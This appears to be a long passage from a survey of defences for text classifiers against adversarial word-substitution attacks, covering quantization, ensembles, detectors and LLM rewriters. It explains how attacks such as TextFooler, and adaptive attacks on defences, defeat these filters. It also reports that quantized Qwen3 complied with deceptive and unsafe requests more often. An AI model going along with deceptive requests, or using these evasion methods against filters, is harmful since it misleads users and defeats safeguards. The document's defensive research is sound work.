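Quantization can round a model's weights and its activations, which are the values each layer passes to the next. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. Neshaei and colleagues used dynamic quantization, which calculates the scale S and zero point Z while the model runs.

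They use post-training quantization, meaning that the model gets no further training after the rounding. The alternative, quantization-aware training, also rounds the numbers during training so that the weights adapt to it. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the training, so the program usually computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened, and an attacker can do the same.

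### Why rounding might help, and when it makes things worse

Neshaei and colleagues suggest that lower precision makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input. A substituted word shifts the activations, but if the shifts are small enough, the activations still round to the same integers. The later layers then receive the same values as they would from the unaltered text.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, by 1 to 8 steps on the 0–255 colour scale. They then rounded the first layer's output to 3 bits and compared the results for the original and altered images. Rounding brought the two outputs closer together for changes of up to about 3 steps, but pushed them further apart for larger changes.

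Differences also grew from layer to layer, and they grew faster with fewer bits. A change small enough for the first layer to round away can therefore become too large for a later layer to remove.

This damage does not show up in clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues stored activations in 5 bits, the model's clean accuracy only fell from 94.8% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under a simple gradient attack fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 4 bits, accuracy under the attack was 19.0%.

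To fix this, they add a training penalty that discourages layers from enlarging differences. With the strongest penalty they tried, the 5-bit model reached 51.8% accuracy under the same attack and 95.8% on clean images. Most of that improvement came from the penalty, since a full-precision model trained with it reached 49.1% under attack.

Other image studies reach different conclusions about quantization. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* attributes the disagreement to whether each study also trained its models for robustness, and at what stage.

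The rounding-away argument looks weaker for text than for images. In the worked example, 8-bit rounding can erase only differences smaller than 0.01, which is 0.4% of the 2.55 range. Replacing a word usually causes a much larger change. If quantization does protect BERT, the reason is probably something else.

### The gains for BERT and DistilBERT

Neshaei and colleagues tested BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained by knowledge distillation to reproduce BERT's output probabilities. They used SST-2 and MR, the film-review datasets described earlier, and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled by the feeling they express. For each model they generated altered texts with TextFooler, PSO and PWWS.

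The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, before and after quantization to 8 bits.

| Model and dataset | TextFooler | PSO | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 6.0 → 27.0 | 7.0 → 16.0 | 12.0 → 55.7 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.7 → 27.0 | 7.0 → 16.5 | 14.2 → 45.5 |
| BERT, Emotion | 2.0 → 19.9 | 7.8 → 13.5 | 6.9 → 29.3 |
| DistilBERT, Emotion | 1.5 → 15.7 | 5.7 → 9.7 | 5.4 → 27.3 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by an average of 18.68 points over these two datasets only. The gain varied widely by attack, from about 7 points under PSO to about 30 under PWWS.

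In one of the texts where quantization restored the correct label, the attack had changed the phrase "a refreshingly novel ride" to "a refreshfully novel twit". BERT classified the altered review as negative, while the quantized copy of BERT classified it as positive.

Quantization hardly changed clean accuracy. BERT lost 0.6 points on SST-2, 0.7 on Emotion and 0.3 on MR. DistilBERT was unchanged on SST-2, lost 0.15 points on Emotion and gained 1.1 on MR. The paper's conclusion gives the average loss as 0.98%, but these six results average to a loss of about 0.1 points, and no individual loss reaches 0.98.

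BERT's file shrank from 418 to 173 megabytes. Going from 32 bits to 8 should cut it to about a quarter, or 105 megabytes. The actual size is close to that expected if the word vectors stayed at 32 bits and only the layers above them were rounded. If so, the substituted words entered the model at full precision.

Neshaei and colleagues also compared quantization with a basic form of adversarial training, in which they attacked 10% of the training texts with TextFooler and added the altered texts to the training set.

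| BERT, accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Emotion | MR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| Quantization | 19.9 | 41.7 |

Quantization beats adversarial training by an average of 18.8 points and needs no training. But the version of adversarial training tested was weak, and the comparison may also be uneven. The adversarially trained model's score of 5.3% would be surprisingly low if it had been tested on ready-made adversarial texts, since Yoo and Qi's model scored over 70% on such texts. The 5.3% looks more like the result of a new attack run directly against the adversarially trained model, which is a harder test than the quantized model faced.

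According to the paper's limitations section, quantization is not enough as the only defence in a real application ("by no means, it is sufficient as a sole tool"). It should be combined with other methods that would also restore clean accuracy to the original model's level.

### Transferred texts and the decision boundary

Neshaei and colleagues tested the original and quantized models on the same altered texts, and the examples they print are texts that fooled the original. The gains therefore measure how poorly those texts transfer to a quantized copy of the same model.

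TextFooler stops altering a text once the prediction changes, as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) also describes. Its altered texts therefore tend to land just past the decision boundary, where two classes have equal probability. A slight change to the model could be enough to restore the original prediction, which may explain why the attacks transfer poorly.

The earlier film review shows how this could work. The final version, with "toasty" and "comical", had a 0.41 probability of being positive, which corresponds to a gap of −0.36 between the two raw scores. If rounding added 0.4 to that gap, the probability would rise to 0.51 and the label would return to "positive". The original review had a probability of 0.96, a gap of 3.18, so a shift of 0.4 in either direction would leave its label unchanged.

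When an attack has already fooled the original model on almost every text, randomly disturbing that model can hardly change its score except by raising it, because shifts away from the correct label can't make a misclassified text more wrong. Clean accuracy would barely change, as Neshaei and colleagues found.

If this explanation is right, adding a little random noise to BERT's weights should work about as well as quantizing them. The gains should also shrink if the attacker keeps replacing words until the model gives the wrong label a probability of, say, 90%. Neshaei and colleagues tested neither prediction.

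The results fit the explanation fairly well, except under PWWS. On SST-2, quantizing BERT recovered about 24% of the texts that TextFooler had made it misclassify, 10% of those for PSO and 53% of those for PWWS. Shifts that are equally likely in both directions can recover at most half of the misclassified texts, so something else must have contributed to the PWWS result.

Experiments on images support the idea. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained image classifiers at full precision and at 1 to 4 bits, then attacked each one directly and with adversarial images made for the others. These images transferred poorly between precisions. Setting one of the attacks to push images further past the decision boundary improved transfer, except where 1-bit models were involved.

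Direct attacks removed most of the apparent protection. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3% at full precision and between 5% and 9% at 2 to 4 bits. The 1-bit model reached 11%, but its clean accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% at full precision.

Bernhard and colleagues also found that a quantized model can look very robust when tested with the wrong attack. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the image and observing the output. It reduced the full-precision model's accuracy to 0%, but the models with rounded activations kept between 56% and 83%. Rounding had either hidden or exaggerated the effect of the tiny changes, so the estimates were useless. This is called gradient masking, where the model is about as easy to fool as before but the gradients no longer help the attacker find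 inputs that fool it.

### Post-training quantization under a fresh attack

A second study of BERT, by a different team from the one behind MAWP, is harder to explain away. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared ways of compressing a BERT model trained on MNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked the compressed models with TextFooler. The table also gives some of their results on SST-2.

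| Version of BERT | MNLI, clean | MNLI, TextFooler | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 84.5 | 8.1 | 92.0 | 7.5 |
| Post-training quantization, 8 bits | 80.7 | 40.2 | 90.1 | 26.5 |
| Quantization-aware training, 8 bits | 83.4 | 6.8 | 91.4 | 6.6 |
| Post-training quantization, then more training | 82.9 | 7.1 | – | – |
| Attention heads removed | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.4 | 8.1 |

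Post-training quantization raised accuracy under attack on MNLI by 32 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, a much larger drop than in Neshaei and colleagues' experiments. It improves overall accuracy only when more than about 11% of inputs are attacked on MNLI, or about 9% on SST-2.

The quantization-aware model also uses 8 bits, yet it was slightly easier to fool than the original, so low precision alone can't be the source of the protection. Xu and colleagues suggest that post-training quantization acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and that more training brings the overfitting back.

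Training that adapted the weights to the rounding restored much of the clean accuracy but removed all of the robustness. The lost accuracy and the added robustness therefore seem to depend on the same mismatch between the weights and the rounding. Losing clean accuracy does not by itself make a model robust. Removing some of BERT's attention heads, the parts of each layer that relate words to one another, lowered clean accuracy on MNLI almost as much as rounding did but raised accuracy under attack by only one point.

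It matters a great deal whether TextFooler attacked each compressed model directly or only the original. The paper does not say explicitly, but two details suggest direct attacks. It gives a separate query count for each compressed model, which would make little sense if the team had reused one set of altered texts. DistilBERT, which has half as many layers as BERT, also scored only 5.9%. A model that different would probably have classified many more of the texts correctly if they had come from an attack on the original BERT.

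If the attacks were direct, poor transfer between two models cannot explain the 40.2%. TextFooler normally works through all of a text's important words before it fails, so a large rise in failures should greatly increase the average number of queries. On MNLI, however, the average rose only from 89.6 to 91.6. Many searches may have ended early because a substitution seemed to have changed the label, though the change did not last.

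Dynamic quantization could produce that effect. If a model sets its scale from all the texts it is processing together, a text's scores can vary slightly depending on the other texts in the batch. A substitution that only just changes the label while the program compares dozens of candidates might fail when the program rechecks that text alone. Xu and colleagues did not examine this, and it would apply only if their software set the scale in this way. Repeating the attack with a scale fixed in advance would test it.

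They go on to combine post-training quantization with knowledge distillation, which belongs with the question of whether defences add up.

### A vote between high and low precision

Even if quantized models resist some attacks, a developer may not want to give up clean accuracy to use them. In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) proposed an ensemble for image recognition that keeps the full-precision model and adds low-precision ones.

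1. Train one image classifier at full precision and two with weights and activations of 2 to 4 bits, each from different random starting weights.
2. Give all three the same image.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.

The full-precision model should provide the accuracy on clean inputs, and the two low-precision models should provide the robustness. Low-precision arithmetic uses few resources, so the ensemble needs less than 25% more computation and memory than a single full-precision model. An ensemble of three full-precision models would need three times as much.

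The table compares a single full-precision model with EMPIR. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy under attack is the average over four gradient attacks.

| Dataset | Single model, clean | EMPIR, clean | Single model, under attack | EMPIR, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 4.9 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
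| ImageNet | 53.2 | 55.1 | 10.3 | 20.9 |

Sen and colleagues state that EMPIR gains this robustness without sacrificing accuracy on unaltered inputs. That holds for MNIST and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 EMPIR lost 2 points of accuracy, just inside the limit the team had set when choosing which ensembles to report. Such losses are possible because two low-precision models that make the same mistake outvote the more accurate one.

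The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, EMPIR's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 48.5%, compared with 13.4% for the single model. Under PGD it was only 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for the single model and 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen published defences with new attacks they had built, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the defences were for image classifiers, and the attacker had full access to each model.

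To attack EMPIR, they averaged the class probabilities of its three models, treated the result as one classifier and ran 100 steps of PGD against it. They knew that this did not match EMPIR's voting rule, under which an attacker needs to fool only two of the three models. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%, although it could change each pixel by less than a third as much as Sen and colleagues' own test allowed.

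Tramèr and colleagues re-tested two other ensembles on CIFAR-10, neither of which uses low precision. One trained its members to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes, so that a single change would be less likely to fool them all. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy under a 10-step gradient attack. Taking larger steps cut that to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, cut it to 0%.

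The other ensemble gave each member a different yes-or-no question about the image and compared the pattern of answers with a code for each class, so that a few wrong answers would not change the result. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack. The implementation calculated logarithms in a way that made the gradients unreliable. When Tramèr and colleagues bypassed that step, accuracy fell below 20%, and repeated attempts aimed at each wrong class brought it under 5%.

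They conclude that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak". They add that the underlying techniques may have some merit, but showing this convincingly would require testing them against a strong adaptive attack. In all three ensembles, the reported robustness came largely from attacks that had stopped too early or followed bad gradients.

### Refusing to answer when precisions disagree

Because adversarial examples transferred poorly between precisions, Bernhard and colleagues also combined their five models into an ensemble that answered only when enough of them agreed. At least four had to give the same label on CIFAR-10, and all five had to agree on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

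Of the adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack and transferred from the full-precision model, the rule rejected or correctly classified 60% on CIFAR-10 and at least 84% on SVHN. It rejected 13% of clean images in each dataset. It correctly classified 90% of the remaining clean images on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN.

Those percentages are slightly higher than the full-precision model's 89% and 96%, but they exclude the rejected images. The rule correctly labelled about 78% of all clean images on CIFAR-10 and 85% on SVHN. That might be acceptable if a human can review the rejected inputs, but a system that has to answer every time would lose about 11 points of accuracy.

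Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the target system is implemented. They see a role for it against less informed attackers, alongside other protections.

### What a mixed ensemble would face on text

No published study seems to have tested a mixed-precision ensemble of text classifiers under attack. Neshaei and colleagues list such a test as future work. The results for single models give some idea of what to expect.

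The version that needs the fewest resources would pair a trained BERT with its own 8-bit copy and flag any text on which they disagree. Xu and colleagues found that the two give the same label on 89.6% of clean inputs from MNLI and 91.3% from SST-2, so this rule would flag about one clean text in ten.

It would also miss many attacks. In Neshaei and colleagues' SST-2 test, most of the TextFooler texts that fooled BERT also fooled its quantized copy. Those two models share the same training and nearly the same weights, but EMPIR trained its members separately and still failed as a defence. Separate training might make a text ensemble more diverse, but it would remove the main attraction of post-training quantization, which is that it needs no training.

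TextFooler could also attack the pair as a single system. If the service returned the average of the two probabilities, TextFooler would search for substitutions that lowered that average, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with gradients. A fair test would include this attack and compare the mixed pair with two full-precision models as well as with BERT alone.

### Newer language models at low precision

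Developers now routinely quantize language models with billions of parameters, often to 4 bits. Recent studies of these models have not found gains close to the 20 or 30 points reported for BERT, although the studies use different tasks and attacks.

*UniComp* (2026) tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on AdvGLUE, a collection of altered texts for language-understanding tasks. The original model had a robustness score of 44.2. Two versions quantized to 4 bits scored 46.6 and 42.3, and one quantized to 8 bits scored 48.1. The paper defines the score as attack success rate minus accuracy on altered texts, which makes it unclear whether a higher score is better. Either way, the quantized versions stayed within four points of the original. AdvGLUE's texts were altered in advance, so the test did not include new attacks on the quantized versions.

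Results on mathematics problems are similar. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) compared models on altered versions of school-level problems and found that quantization made no significant difference. Pruning, which removes parts of a model, did much more harm.

Model size may matter, but the evidence conflicts. Neshaei and colleagues saw larger gains for BERT than for DistilBERT in four of six comparisons and suggested that quantization helps larger models more. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found the opposite pattern in twelve models that write computer code, which it tested by altering the characters, words or sentences of their instructions. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became more robust after quantization, while most of those above 7 billion were more robust at full precision. BERT and DistilBERT both have far fewer than 1 billion parameters,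 and the difference between them is too small to establish a trend.

Quantization can also weaken behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 16 bits and at lower precision. Each test used 300 prompts, and another language model judged the replies.

| Share of replies (%) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits (AWQ) | 4 bits (plain) |
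|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Handled ordinary user requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Went along with deceptive requests | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Complied with unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

AWQ is a 4-bit method that protects the weights that most affect the output. Under plain 4-bit rounding, the model followed explicit instructions about as well as before, but it went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often. With only 300 prompts, the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues also show that an attacker can construct inputs that affect mainly the quantized version of a model. Developers who build a content filter on such a model therefore need to run the attacks on the exact version they will deploy, since results for the full-precision original may not carry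 over.

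## The case for detecting and repairing altered text

Adversarial training and quantization change the classifier, so they can affect its answer to any text, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and modify its input. If a filter detects the altered texts and repairs only those, every ordinary text reaches the classifier as it was written, and accuracy on clean inputs stays the same.

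Filters are also convenient because most don't need the classifier's weights, so a company can put one in front of a model it rents and replace the filter when new attacks appear. But filters also mistake some clean texts for altered ones, and whether they preserve clean accuracy depends on how often this happens and what the system does next.

### What a false alarm costs

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags about 10% of clean texts, which count as false alarms, then report the share of altered texts it catches at that setting.

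Suppose a review site receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are altered, and its detector flags 98% of the altered texts and 10% of the clean ones. It flags 98 altered texts and 990 clean ones, so about ten in every eleven flags are false. If the site rejects flagged texts, it rejects a tenth of the texts from honest users. If employees review them instead, they have to read 1,088 texts to find 98 attacks.

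Repairing the flagged texts and classifying them anyway costs less:

clean accuracy lost = false-alarm rate × net share of falsely flagged texts whose label the repair spoils

If a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean texts, and the repair step causes one in twenty of those to be misclassified, accuracy on clean inputs falls by half a percentage point. Supporters of detection and repair usually have this kind of system in mind.

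### Rare words as a warning sign

Attack programs tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this for several attacks. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, a typical replaced word was about twelve times as common in the training data as its substitute. Their detector, FGWS, turns this pattern against the attacker:

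1. Find the words in the text that are rarer than a set limit.
2. Replace each with its most common near-synonym, if that synonym is more common than the word itself.
3. Classify the text before and after these replacements.
4. Flag the text if the probability of the originally predicted class falls by more than a threshold.

In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and RoBERTa classified it as negative. FGWS changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the probability of "positive" returned to 99.9%.

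FGWS caught 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks on IMDB, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, where the sentences are much shorter, it caught only 65.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%.

Mozes and colleagues also applied the replacements to every clean text, flagged or not, which lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. Repairing only the flagged texts would probably not reduce these losses much. FGWS flags a text when the replacements lower the classifier's confidence, and the clean texts that the replacements cause it to misclassify are mostly those where confidence falls furthest, so FGWS would tend to flag them.

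Even so, the replacements do more good than harm if the attacker does not adapt and attacks are common enough. They raised RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 texts altered by PWWS from 57.4% to 78.2%, so they improve overall accuracy when more than about 8% of inputs are attacked. On IMDB, where the gain was larger and the loss on clean texts smaller, that threshold is below 1%.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by using only substitutes that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer words to choose from. Mozes and colleagues leave open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeed.

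### Words that look out of place

A common word can still be wrong for its sentence. *RTD-Guard*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), looks for such words with a model called ELECTRA, which its developers trained on replaced-token detection. In that training, one network hides about 15% of a text's tokens and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates for each token whether it is original or a replacement. A word-substitution attack produces much the same kind of text, so RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator with no further training:

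1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of having been replaced.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the original and the masked text.
4. The program flags the text if the probability of the original answer has changed by more than about 0.3.

In a news item about an e-mail scam, TextFooler-style edits turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter" and changed the label from science to world news. The discriminator identified the new words, and masking them restored the science label with a probability of 0.96.

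Other detectors rely on how words affect the classifier's confidence. WDR deletes each word in turn, which takes one query per word, records how the probabilities change and passes these changes to a second classifier trained to recognise attacks. GradMask uses gradients to find the most influential words, so it needs access to the classifier's internals. It then masks one or two of those words and measures the change in confidence.

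The table shows the share of altered AG News items that each method caught while flagging 10% of clean items, and how long each method took to check 2,444 items. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 123 |
| FGWS (word frequency) | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 78 |
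| GradMask (confidence) | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 168 |
| WDR (confidence) | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 384 |
| RTD-Guard (replaced tokens) | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 35 |

FGWS does worst against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT and so is less likely to choose rare words. RTD-Guard performs best against all three attacks and is the fastest, although it takes four times as long as the classifier alone.

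Zhu, Li and colleagues explain why choosing words to mask by their influence on the classifier works poorly. In an unaltered review such as "a refreshingly warm and funny film", the most influential words are probably "warm" and "funny". Masking them removes the meaning, so the classifier's confidence drops and the detector raises a false alarm. In clean text, the words that look most out of place are usually names and rare terms, which the classifier often doesn't need. As a result, masking more words made GradMask worse but left RTD-Guard as good as before or better.

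Many services could not accept the false-alarm rate at which these detection rates were measured, and the study gives no detection rates for a stricter false-alarm rate such as 1%. All three test datasets also contain fairly long texts. Masking five tokens barely affects a 150-word review, but it removes about a quarter of a 20-word sentence, so false alarms may be more common on short texts.

The test also assumes that the attacker can query the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could download the same discriminator and discard any substitute it rates as out of place. This would leave fewer words to choose from, much as the frequency restriction did, but Zhu, Li and colleagues did not test how many attacks would still succeed.

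Detecting misspellings requires other signals. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a filter that flags words that are rare, to which a small language model assigns low probability, or that split into unusually many tokens. It replaces each flagged word with the most common known word within two character edits. This restored the original word in 67% of the corrupted cases. The test used mathematics and yes-or-no questions given to large language models, so the result may differ for a classifier.

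### ATINTER, a model trained to undo attacks

A repair program can also work without a detector if it has learned which texts to leave unchanged. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* introduced ATINTER, which passes every input through a rewriting model, a version of Google's T5 language model that takes in one text and produces another.

1. Run TextFooler against the classifier on every training text, and keep the result of each successful substitution as well as the final altered text.
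2. Pair every one of these versions with the original text, which is the output that the rewriter should produce.
3. Pair each original text with itself, so that the rewriter also learns to copy clean text unchanged.
4. Train T5 on all the pairs for five passes through the data.
5. In use, send each incoming text to the rewriter and the rewritten text to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

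In the earlier film-review example, the rewriter would learn to turn both "a refreshingly warm and comical film" and "a refreshingly toasty and comical film" back into the original. The first version did not fool the classifier, but it lowered the probability of the correct label. Training on such half-finished attacks helps because an attacker has to build on them, and undoing the first step makes the second harder to find.

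The table shows BERT's results without and with ATINTER. The attack rows give adversarial accuracy, which is 100 minus the attack success rate, as in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*.

| Test | SST-2 | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.4 → 92.0 | 94.9 → 94.7 | 83.5 → 83.0 |
| TextFooler | 4.8 → 24.0 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 |
| PWWS | 13.4 → 22.9 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 2.4 → 10.9 |
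| TextBugger | 31.3 → 40.5 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 4.2 → 9.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6 → 25.3 | 38.9 → 49.7 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| BAE | 33.9 → 34.2 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 19.3 → 20.4 |

With the defence, accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from about 4% to 22% on SST-2 and from 17% to 69% on AG News. Accuracy on clean text fell so little that the defence breaks even when about 2% of inputs are attacked on SST-2 and 0.4% on AG News. The clean-text loss on AG News was two of the 1,000 items tested.

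For news items, this is better than the result of any single BERT model in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the undefended score was about the same. For short film-review sentences, the result is modest. A news item usually contains several words that indicate its topic, so the rewriter may need to restore only some of them, whereas the sentiment of a short review can depend on one adjective.

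ATINTER also helped against attacks unseen in training, including DeepWordBug's misspellings. The exception was BAE, which uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit their context well. A rewriter trained to leave natural text alone is unlikely to change them.

The SST-2 rewriter also works with other classifiers. Without retraining, it raised adversarial accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. None lost more than 0.7 points of accuracy on clean text.

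The same rewriter, trained on SST-2, gave mixed results on other datasets. On MR, which also consists of film reviews, adversarial accuracy reached 29.3%, compared with 21.1% for a rewriter trained on MR itself, probably because SST-2 has about six times as much training data. On AG News, adversarial accuracy rose to 30.8%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On MNLI, adversarial accuracy reached 2.8%. A rewriter trained on film reviews therefore doesn't reliably protect classifiers on other kinds of text, and it also copies such text less faithfully.

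Larger rewriters protect better. The table gives SST-2 results, with adversarial accuracy averaged over the five attacks.

| Rewriter | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Average adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.4 | 20.4 |
| T5 small | 60 million | 92.4 | 21.9 |
| T5 base | 220 million | 92.0 | 29.4 |
| T5 large | 770 million | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| T5 3B | 3 billion | 92.1 | 45.9 |

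The smallest rewriter barely improves on the undefended score. The largest more than doubles that score with no clear effect on clean accuracy, but it has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the BERT classifier it protects.

Even the base version is slow, taking 95 milliseconds per prediction compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier. The delay applies to every text, attacked or not, because there is no detector to let clean texts skip the rewriter. ADFAR combines a detector with other defences, but it protected classifiers on SST-2 less well than ATINTER against TextFooler and lost more clean accuracy.

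### Can an attacker fool the rewriter?

A rewriter is itself a language model, so an attacker might look for edits that it fails to undo or makes worse. The ATINTER paper raises this objection and gives two reasons why such an attack would be difficult. The attacker sees only the classifier's probabilities, not the rewriter's. It is also hard to find a small change to a text-generating model's input that produces a small, chosen change in its output.

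Neither reply is decisive. TextFooler doesn't need the rewriter's probabilities, because it can treat the rewriter and classifier as a single system and use only the final output. It appears to have been run this way in the published tests, since its average number of queries on SST-2 rose from 95 to 137 when ATINTER was added. Reusing texts made against BERT alone would not have raised that number. In these tests, the attack still succeeded on 76% of the sentences that the system had classified correctly.

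The second reply assumes that the attacker needs to control the rewriter's output, but finding substitutes so natural that the rewriter copies them may be enough. BAE seems to find such substitutes already, although it isn't designed to fool a rewriter. An attacker who trained a similar rewriter could search for them in private and submit only the most promising texts.

ATINTER's developers acknowledge that they did not explore attacks aimed at the rewriter, and they advise users to check for such attacks. ATINTER was therefore tested fairly against standard attacks, which is not true of many defences, but it was not tested against adaptive ones.

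### Rewriting with a large language model

If larger rewriters protect better, a large language model should be an excellent rewriter, and it may need no training. Earlier repair methods used much smaller models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces the idea of repairing text to a method that masks some of the words and uses a BERT-like model to fill them in again. A later method, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the vectors inside the classifier and then removes it, repairing the vectors instead of the words.

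*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores. GPT-4o produces three new versions of each text: a paraphrase, a summary and a translation into another language and back. The classifier labels all three, and the majority label becomes the prediction. For users who can't send their data to an outside service, the team also trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting, using 10,000 sentences from the internet. The classifier was BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on AG News.

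| Rewriter and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 91.7 → 92.1 | 4.7 → 79.1 |
| GPT-4o, AG News | 94.6 → 92.4 | 17.3 → 86.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 91.7 → 88.8 | 4.7 → 74.0 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 94.6 → 88.8 | 17.3 → 82.0 |

Jiang and colleagues stress that rewriting can improve clean accuracy, as it did on SST-2. But all the percentages in the table fit a test set of 277 texts. If that was its size, the 0.36-point gain on SST-2 is one text, and the 2.2-point loss on AG News is six. The GPT-2 versions lost eight and sixteen texts, which is harder to attribute to chance. A small rewriter that paraphrases everything can therefore do more harm to clean text than ATINTER, which learned to copy it.

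The gains under attack may also be overstated. The team attacked the undefended classifiers and then had GPT-4o rewrite the resulting texts, so the attacker never queried the whole pipeline. As with quantization, poor transfer may explain part of the gain. A paraphrase changes much more than rounding does, and poor transfer alone is unlikely to account for a gain of 70 points, but the test can't show how much it contributed.

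The comparison with ATINTER may also be uneven. ATINTER scored 24.2% on SST-2 in this study, almost the same as the 24.0% in its own paper, where the attack seems to have run against the full pipeline. If ATINTER was again attacked as part of the full pipeline, while GPT-4o repaired texts that had been altered in advance, part of the gap between their scores comes from ATINTER having the harder test.

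A fair test would let TextFooler submit each trial text to the rewriter and classifier together. This would be expensive because every query would require three calls to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's wording also varies between calls, so researchers would need to average the classifier's raw scores over several rewrites, as Li and colleagues recommend for defences that take a vote.

Some other published gains rely on information that a deployed system would not have. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to repair AG News items altered by TextFooler, which raised BERT's accuracy on them to 81.3%. Their main prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to that label. When they asked only for a paraphrase, which needs no label, accuracy was 52.7%, still far above the 19.4% they list for undefended BERT.

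Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, gave their rewriter, LLAMOS, a more realistic task. Its prompt includes a warning that the text may have been attacked, and instructions to make as few changes as possible and leave natural texts as they are. The attacker, PromptAttack, is a language model that makes small edits to characters, words or whole sentences. Across six tasks with GPT-3.5 as the classifier, LLAMOS cut the average attack success rate from 42.3% to 13.2%. The study doesn't report clean accuracy after rewriting, so it is unknown whether the rewriter left natural texts alone.

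In another test of LLAMOS, an attacker altered the repaired texts again. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 56.3%, then recovered to 84.4% after another repair. The 84.4% is closer to what a protected system would achieve, because the 56.3% was measured before the texts went back through LLAMOS. Even so, the test was not a full attack on the pipeline, because the attacker did not search for edits that would survive the repair. Some of the new edits also changed the meaning, such as replacing "appreciate" with "depreciate", so a human reader might well agree with the changed label.

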